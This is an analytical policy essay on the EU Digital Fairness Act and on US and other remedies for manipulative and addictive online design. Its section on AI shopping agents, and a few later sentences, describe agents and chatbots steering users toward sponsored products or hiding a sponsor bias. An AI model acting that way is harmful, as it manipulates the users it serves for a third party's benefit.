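A blacklist would ban some designs in all circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that it has ten entries, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Existing law often forbids such tricks, but regulators have had to prove in each case that they were unfair. The Commission could add to the list without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover practices in physical shops, because the act applies there too. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether the Commission may create new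 bans without the legislature.

Some of the other rules target predictable mistakes. A free trial could not become a paid subscription unless the customer actively accepted, so firms could no longer earn money from people who forget to cancel a trial. Sellers would also have to show the full price before checkout. In video games, paid loot boxes with random prizes would be illegal for under-18s. Adults could still buy them, but would see the odds and could switch loot boxes off.

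### Switches for addictive features

Article 17 would let people turn off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, infinite scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. With autoplay off, the next video would still be the one with the highest predicted engagement, but the user would have to tap to start it.

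The proposal also makes clear that consumer law can apply when nobody buys anything. The law judges a practice partly by whether it leads people to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. Sibony and colleagues point out that the new text counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. The provider of a free feed could then break consumer law by using unfair means to keep people scrolling.

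Domínguez de Olazábal is an adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. Her main objection is that the act leaves people to protect themselves. Before the proposal appeared, EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had called for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. The Commission considered this for attention-maximising features but, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, rejected it in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tiresome that the public blamed the law. She also warns that a company might cite the option to turn features off as a defence for a manipulative design.

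She adds that 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off until people opted in. That figure shows little about the wider public, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act factual summary report* (2025) also warns that responses to the consultation do not represent the EU population.

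The evidence on defaults supports EDRi more strongly. Few people look for a setting, as the hidden likes showed. But most people in the American study of phone use set time limits and kept them when a survey guided them through the process. Requiring every user to consider a switch when opening an account might therefore have far more effect than putting it in a menu, and would still leave the choice to the user.

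Other critics think the Commission has gone too far. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, calls "addictive design" a made-up category. It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might also cover books and television.

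ITIF is right that social media addiction is not an established diagnosis, but a rule that gives people a switch is justified if many of them use an app more than they want to, as the phone study found. The objection is stronger against rules that single out particular features, because that study did not test autoplay or infinite scroll. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, urged lawmakers to design any rules carefully so that people keep the benefits of these features. An optional switch meets this concern better than a ban.

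The Commission's estimates of the harm also depend on how it values time. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, reports official data that put consumers' losses from problematic digital practices at €10.3 billion a year. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the impact assessment's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year (about €30 per person in the EU), including the value of lost time. Since the harm prevented is larger than the total losses Kitson reports, the two figures probably count different things.

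If the act saved someone ten hours of unwanted scrolling a year, the benefit would be €100 at €10 an hour, but about €3 at the phone study's estimate of less than 30 cents an hour.

### The KIDS Act

In September 2026, the Commission separately proposed stricter protection for children in the KIDS Act. Kitson reports that the EU plans to ban children under 13 from social media and require companies to make their platforms safe for older minors. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions.

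Several rules in the proposed Digital Fairness Act apply only when a trader knows that a customer is a minor, but the act does not require traders to check customers' ages. It leaves age checks to the proposed KIDS Act. If Parliament and the Council weakened or delayed that law, a trader could more easily say that it did not know a customer was a minor.

### Personalised ads and prices

Article 12 would ban ads based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, or if the profiling uses specially protected data, such as information on health, religion or sexual orientation. The DSA already has similar rules for online platforms, so Article 12 would mainly change the rules for other traders.

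According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option in the impact assessment included a ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities in general. Article 12 lacks this ban, which matters because most of the vulnerabilities in the commercial cases did not involve protected data. Records of missed payments and clicks on scam ads are not in a protected category. An advertiser could still use such data to find people who were short of money, unless a regulator showed that the practice was unfair under the act's general rules.

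Article 13, on personalised prices, would ban those "reasonably likely to cause harm" if the trader knew with reasonable certainty that the customer was a minor or vulnerable. This would probably not help Farid, who would overpay for an online course because he overestimates how much of it he will finish, since such optimism hardly makes someone vulnerable in the legal sense.

Traders would not have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy, since a duty to identify vulnerable customers would require companies to examine everyone's circumstances. But a company can also avoid the ban by not finding out which customers are vulnerable. For example, its pricing model can set higher prices for desperate people without anyone at the company labelling them as desperate.

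Much therefore depends on who counts as vulnerable. The old directive referred to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The new text adds misfortunes or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that a person's situation can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses how ordinary such situations are, and lists financial pressure, exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness. A compulsive gambler might meet the new test, but someone who is just tired late at night probably would not, even though a video app may be able to predict exactly when that person will keep watching.

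DSA Observatory (2026) had suggested a more general approach in a policy brief in May. The law would state explicitly that exploiting digital asymmetry or vulnerability breaches the professional care that traders owe consumers. Digital asymmetry means a company knows far more about its customers than they know about it, and controls the screen on which they choose. Such a rule could protect people who are not in a vulnerable group, but courts would have to decide when ordinary persuasion becomes exploitation.

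### AI agents that earn commissions

Article 26 would apply to AI agents that can make purchases for a consumer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, explains that users would choose how much freedom to give an agent. They could confirm every contract, confirm only some (for example, those above a certain price), or let the agent act alone.

If the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract, or had another conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the user had allowed it to act without asking. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to €15 on detergent without asking. The agent finds a suitable one for €9 from a shop that pays no commission, and a similar one for €14 from a shop that pays the provider €2. It could buy the first immediately, but would have to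 disclose the commission and ask before buying the second.

The lawyers conclude that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone within its instructions, while one funded by sponsors would have to ask the user about each purchase that involves a conflict of interest. Frequent interruptions make an agent less convenient, so the rule gives providers a commercial reason to avoid commissions. Unlike most of the act, it affects how profitable it is to mix advertising with advice.

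Disclosure itself may protect people less, as chatbot experiments suggest that sponsorship labels have only a weak effect. If the agent presents the €14 detergent persuasively and does not mention the €9 one, many users will probably confirm the purchase. They would be better protected if the agent also had to show the best option that nobody had paid it to propose. The rule is also harder to apply to a shop's own assistant, which the article covers too. The assistant may receive no commission, but the shop still earns more when the assistant recommends premium burger patties.

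### Financial services and enforcement

Article 26 does not apply to financial services, so its rule on conflicts would not cover an agent that arranged a payday loan for a commission. Yet chatbots told to favour a sponsor did especially badly with such loans. Financial rules may still restrict such an agent.

The act also keeps the 2005 directive's derogation for financial services, which lets each country impose stricter rules than the EU's but does not exempt lenders from the law. A government could therefore go further against hidden late fees, but borrowers' protection would depend on where they lived. The campaign group Finance Watch told AFP, whose report Kitson carries, that the plans "lack ambition" in this area and that firms could still pay influencers to promote risky investments.

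The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for serious infringements across the EU. This power would come from a separate reform of consumer law enforcement (Benton, 2026, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*). In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine available to national authorities would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. If a company had €10 billion in worldwide turnover, €500 million of it in those countries, a 4% limit would allow national fines of up to €20 million, while the Commission could fine it up to €600 million.

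The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, that is a short period for a law that would make companies redesign interfaces across the consumer internet.

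## Duties of loyalty, damages and a choice of ranking system

European law mostly requires firms to disclose information, offer certain options and avoid certain tricks. Other proposals would change whose interests a recommender has to serve, who runs it, or how much a firm pays when it harms its users. Much of the debate about these proposals comes from the United States, where free-speech law limits how governments can regulate feeds.

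### A duty of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, which means they have a legal duty to put the people who depend on them first. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies should owe similar duties to the people whose data they hold. Users cannot see what a company does with their data, often have to rely on it anyway, and constantly hear that they can trust it. In the United States, a law can stop a lawyer from exploiting a client's secrets without violating the lawyer's freedom of speech, and Balkin thinks the same reasoning would allow a law to stop online companies from exploiting their users' data.

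Balkin's duty is less strict than a doctor's. Under it, a company could still sell advertising, but it could not win people's trust and then use what it learned against them. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog (2021) propose a broader rule that would forbid companies to design products or use data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

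Under the broader rule, the shop in the opening example could not put product B first once it could predict that buyers would lose $3, however large its margin on B. It could still earn $5 on product A, because a duty of loyalty allows it to make a profit. Under Balkin's version, a court might object only if the shop had used personal data to find customers who were likely to fall for B.

Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) argued against a duty of loyalty to users in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to shareholders. If a social network earns more when people stay longer than they want to, its directors cannot be loyal to both shareholders and users. Khan and Pozen expected a duty mild enough to fit the existing business to change little, and thought it might distract from breaking up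 or restructuring the largest companies.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors may pursue profit only within the law, and that duties to users would be part of the law. Investment firms with shareholders of their own already owe duties to clients. This answers the legal objection that duties to users would conflict with duties to shareholders, but not the practical objection that a strict duty might outlaw feeds that depend on engagement, while a vague one would leave judges to decide how far a platform may encourage scrolling before it is disloyal to users.

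Financial advice offers some evidence on what such duties achieve. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) compared sales of deferred annuities, a kind of retirement investment, between US states that impose a fiduciary duty on brokers and states that do not. They found that the duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point. If $100,000 grows for 20 years at 4.25% instead of 4%, the client ends up with about $10,800 more. They also concluded that the duty restrained bad advice and did not merely add paperwork.

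Loyalty does not make an adviser competent, however. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero found that Canadian advisers bought expensive funds and chased past returns with their own money, just as they did with their clients'. A platform that sincerely mistook viewing time for satisfaction would make a similar error. The value of an evening on Instagram is also much harder to measure than an investment return, so a court would find it harder to decide when a platform had failed a user.

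Nobody has tested a duty of loyalty on a large recommender. In 2018 a group of US senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would have created duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality for online services, but Congress did not pass it.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it does without changing the firm's aims. If a feature earns a platform $5 million and does $20 million of harm, the platform loses money on it once it has to pay for more than a quarter of the harm. This holds even if every user stays, so liability can deter harms that the fear of losing customers does not.

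In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first case of its kind, finding Meta and YouTube negligent (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM or Kaley, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health. The jury found that both companies knew their design was dangerous, or likely to be dangerous, for minors and failed to give adequate warning. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than the law required.

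The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". Meta's share of the total was 70%, or $4.2 million, which is about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue. Google's share was the remaining $1.8 million.

The companies mainly disputed causation. Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's records showed that she had watched its endless feed of short videos for about a minute a day on average. But her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

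Section 230 protects platforms from liability for users' posts, so jurors had to ignore the content of what Kaley had seen. Her lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. This distinction between content and design is difficult to apply to recommenders, since much of what makes an endless feed hard to leave is how its posts are ranked. The verdict therefore gives little guidance on how a platform should rank posts.

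In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). She also denied requests for a new trial, and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

### Settlements without precedents

The case was a "bellwether", a test case that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. The same California proceeding includes more than 3,000 cases, and a federal proceeding combines a similar number. In August a federal appeals court let about 2,400 suits proceed without deciding whether Section 230 bars them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*).

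Later that month Meta settled with the states, ending a federal trial at which Mark Zuckerberg had been expected to testify (Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, reports that Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion. That is about a month of its revenue and a much more serious cost than one jury award. In September, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million.

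Individual claims have also ended before trial. A second test trial was due in July, but three companies settled and the plaintiff dropped the case against Meta. Another was about to open in November when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with two teenagers on confidential terms.

Settlements pay victims sooner and spare them a trial, but they set no precedent and the companies do not admit liability. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor quoted by Bansal, says the companies have decent defences on causation but do not want to risk a massive verdict. If he is right, they are settling partly because they fear juries, and designers can learn little from the payments about which features did the damage. A company might respond by removing a harmless feature and keeping a harmful one that is harder to explain in court.

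### Laws on addictive feeds for minors

Two American states have tried to set rules in advance. California's SB 976 forbids platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds" (streams personalised from their past behaviour) without a parent's verified consent. It also requires platforms to turn personalisation off by default for minors and limit their default feed to an hour a day, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). From 2027, platforms must assess whether users are minors.

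New York's SAFE for Kids Act has a similar definition. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) explains that platforms must confirm that a user is an adult or get a parent's consent before providing a restricted feed. Search results and feeds based on the accounts a person follows can fall outside the definition. Platforms need separate consent to send minors notifications about restricted feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. The state published its final rules in July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027 unless a court blocks them.

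One argument for these laws is that they restrict the feed by default. A child does not have to find a setting or recognise a problem, and a parent who thinks the feed is harmless can allow it. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), the judge in the California case describes the concerns behind SB 976, including those in a US Surgeon General report that linked children's social media use to poor sleep, depression and self-harm.

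The platforms' main objection is that choosing what to show is speech protected by the First Amendment. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated platforms' content moderation as protected expression. NetChoice, a trade association, was the first to challenge the California law, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it take effect, partly because the association had not shown how each company's feed worked and what it expressed (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*). Meta, TikTok and YouTube then filed their own suits in November (Daily Journal, *Social media giants relaunch fight against state's personalized-feed ban*, 2025).

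On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the provisions the companies had challenged. He accepted that moderation can express values, as when a platform bans posts about self-harm. But he found that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that the user will watch them, not to express a view about cats.

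It is doubtful that such feeds simply mirror their users, because Twitter's ranking showed people political posts they did not want to see more of, and X's ranked feed changed some users' opinions. Davila's legal point does not depend on the reflection being accurate, since a distorted reflection need not express a message either. A better reply for the companies is that setting the ranking weights can involve values as well as prediction, since someone has to decide how many likes a reply is worth and whether to penalise toxic posts.

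Davila refused another request to pause the law later in August, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. In September the companies asked the appeals court to block enforcement (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). The appeal is still undecided. NetChoice sued over New York's rules on 23 November.

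Users also have free-speech interests. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, gives the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the law unlawfully restricts what teenagers can receive from other users. Supporters can answer that teenagers may still search and follow whomever they like. Age checks also burden adults, who have to complete them to keep a personalised feed. New York does not require government identification and limits what companies may do with the information. Vielkind (2026), in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, describes one company that estimates age from a face scan or from where an email address has been used before.

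Another weakness is that both laws define harmful feeds mainly by their use of personal data rather than by their objective. A feed that used a teenager's survey answers to learn which posts she would later regret seeing would probably need a parent's consent, while one that showed everybody the posts with the most furious replies probably would not. The laws may still reduce unwanted scrolling, since personalisation is effective at prolonging it, but they would also discourage some of the better rankings.

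### Choosing someone else's ranking

In *How to Save Democracy from Technology* (2021), Francis Fukuyama, Barak Richman and Ashish Goel proposed that users choose an outside provider, rather than the platform, to filter and order what they see. They called the provider's software "middleware" because it would sit between the platform and the user. The platform would supply the posts, the provider would score them, and the platform's app would display the result.

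Fukuyama and his co-authors were mainly worried about a few companies' power over political debate, but middleware is also relevant to users' interests. A person who dislikes Facebook's ranking now has to leave Facebook and lose touch with friends who stay. With middleware, she could change the ranking without leaving. One provider might put the holiday photo above the political insult by subtracting predicted regret, while another might show the newest posts first.

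Daphne Keller, a Stanford specialist in platform law who used to work for Google, supported the aim but set out several obstacles in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021). The hardest is privacy. To rank Carla's feed, a provider needs to read what her friends have posted, including posts meant only for friends. Carla has agreed to this, but her friends have not. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an app on Facebook collected data about its users' friends in much this way. If the provider sees only public posts, or only those of friends who consent, privacy improves but the feed may be missing many posts.

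Keller also asked who would pay. Providers would need computers, engineers and perhaps moderators who understand many languages, and each would repeat some of the others' work. Fukuyama and his co-authors suggested that platforms share their revenue. If a provider received a fifth of the revenue in the earlier scrolling example, it would earn four cents from 100 posts and eight from 200, so it would profit from longer scrolling, as the platform does. A fixed payment per user would remove that incentive, though the provider might then spend as little as possible on ranking.

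Bluesky has tried a version of the idea since 2023. Anyone can build a feed that other users can add to their app. When someone opens the feed, its operator's server returns a list of posts for the app to display. Bluesky's posts are public, so these feeds largely avoid Keller's privacy problem, but they don't show how to solve it on Facebook.

Bluesky users have built tens of thousands of these feeds, many of them on a single subject such as science or birdwatching. Outside ranking is therefore technically possible, and plenty of people will do it for little or no money. The number of feeds does not show whether most people would use them, since someone can add a feed of bird photographs and still spend the evening in the default one. Take-up on Instagram would probably be lower than on Bluesky, which attracts people who are unusually interested in alternatives to large platforms. Take-up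 of platforms' other settings suggests that it would be a few per cent unless people had to choose a provider when they signed up.

A choice of provider helps most when users can tell which one serves them well. If a provider learned to flatter its users or hook them, the people it harmed might be the last to switch. Middleware also doesn't remove the pressure to be on a platform because everyone else is.

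### Taxing digital advertising

Some economists propose taxing digital advertising to make it a less attractive business. In 2019, Paul Romer proposed a tax on revenue from targeted digital ads. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson suggested a 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. They hope companies would turn to subscriptions and other models that depend less on collecting data and holding attention.

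Whether a tax on ad revenue makes a platform switch to subscriptions depends heavily on the rate. If a platform can earn $10 a month per user from ads or $6 from subscriptions, it will keep ads under a 10% tax, which leaves it with $9, but switch under a 50% tax, which leaves it with $5. If the platform stays with ads, the tax does little to improve its ranking. A 50% tax cuts the revenue from two feeds from $10 and $8 to $5 and $4, so the platform still chooses the first.

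Existing taxes have been much lower. Maryland passed the first American tax on digital advertising in 2021, with rates from 2.5% to 10%, and has faced legal challenges ever since. Austria introduced a 5% tax on online advertising in 2020, and Google added a 5% charge for ads shown there. Advertisers therefore paid at least part of the tax, and may have passed some of it on to customers. Neither tax was large enough to test whether a platform would change its business.

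The other objection is that subscriptions exclude people who cannot pay, or leave them with a worse free service. Charging users directly also does not guarantee better treatment, as gambling operators and card issuers show. A charge for a specific harm, such as a penalty on suspicious ads, would be better targeted than a tax that falls equally on ads for scams and ads for running shoes.

### Experiments that last a year

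*Better Feeds* (2025), a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, asks platforms to design recommenders for "long-term user value", meaning results that fit what people want when they think ahead. Its proposals include disclosing what the systems optimise, giving minors better defaults, and running experiments that last at least a year.

In such an experiment, a platform withholds its changes from a small random group and compares that group with everyone else. With 10,000 survey answers from each group, a platform would have a good chance of finding a difference as small as 0.04 standard deviations, less than half the gain in well-being that researchers found when they paid people to use social media less. The proposal is feasible because platforms already run long comparisons for their own purposes, as Facebook did with notifications. The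 main change would be letting outsiders see the results and auditors check them.

A company could still choose questions likely to produce favourable answers, and people who had quit in disgust might not answer at all. Regulators could reduce both problems by setting some of the questions and requiring platforms to follow up with people who left. Comparing individuals also misses harms that spread between them. If a new feature makes a whole school more anxious about missing out, pupils without the feature will feel worse too, and the comparison will understate the harm. Withholding the feature from entire schools or towns would help.

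A company that publishes evidence that a profitable feature is harmful does not have to remove it, but the evidence could make other remedies work. Plaintiffs struggle to prove that particular features cause harm. A year-long trial of autoplay could establish its average effect, though not its effect on a particular teenager. A legal duty to run the trial would also matter, because companies that fear lawsuits have a reason not to investigate whether their features cause harm.

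### Information, transparency and inspection

Bar-Gill and Sunstein's remedies also begin with information. In CHIBE's *Q&A with Dr. Cass Sunstein on new book “Algorithmic Harm”*, Sunstein distinguishes between telling people what they need to know about their own choice and telling them what the algorithm is doing. His example is a hair restoration product that a company markets to people who are too optimistic about it. The first disclosure would give them the product's success rate, while the second would tell them that the company targeted them because of their optimism.

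A lender could use its predictions for the first kind. Ben might have chosen the other card if the offer had said that people with records like his usually paid late four times a year. Lenders have little reason to volunteer this, so the law would have to require it. Even then, it might help only modestly, since the CARD Act's limits on fees saved borrowers far more than the new information it put on bills.

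*Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023) says that regulators should in some cases police how companies design and use algorithms, looking especially for the exploitation of consumers' ignorance and bias. The paper warns that this exploitation may fall more heavily on women and people of colour. Regulators would need methods for interpreting models whose workings are not obvious even to their owners.

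Reading the code may not be enough, because nothing in the pricing model that treated Eva and Farid alike would show that Farid was overconfident. An inspector would also need to know how many buyers finished the online course, and whether the model set higher prices for those who usually did not. Inspection therefore depends on records of what happened after the sale, which many companies have no commercial reason to collect.

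### Matching the remedy to the problem

The cases differed in who paid the firm, how soon people noticed harm and how easily they could leave. Each proposal would mainly change one of these conditions or make up for it where it is unfavourable.

| Proposal | Condition it would change | Where it would help least |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | Who pays: the payer could no longer decide what comes first | Where nobody can say what is good for the person |
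| Damages | Leaving: the firm would pay for harm even if people stayed | Where causes are hard to prove |
| Limits on feeds for minors | Leaving: children could stop more easily | Harms to adults, and feeds without personal data |
| Middleware | Leaving: people could reject the ranking and keep their friends | Harm that users do not notice |
| Advertising tax | Who pays: subscriptions would become more attractive | Firms whose customers already pay them |
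| Long experiments and disclosure | How soon harm is noticed | Harm that people see but cannot escape |
| Inspection of algorithms | None directly: it would stop firms from profiting from mistakes | Where nobody records later outcomes |

A compulsive gambler already pays the operator directly and sees each loss at once, so neither an advertising tax nor better information would help him much. He needs a rule that stops the offers or makes the operator pay for the harm. By contrast, someone whose chatbot favours a sponsor without telling her could switch to another assistant in a minute if she knew about the bias.
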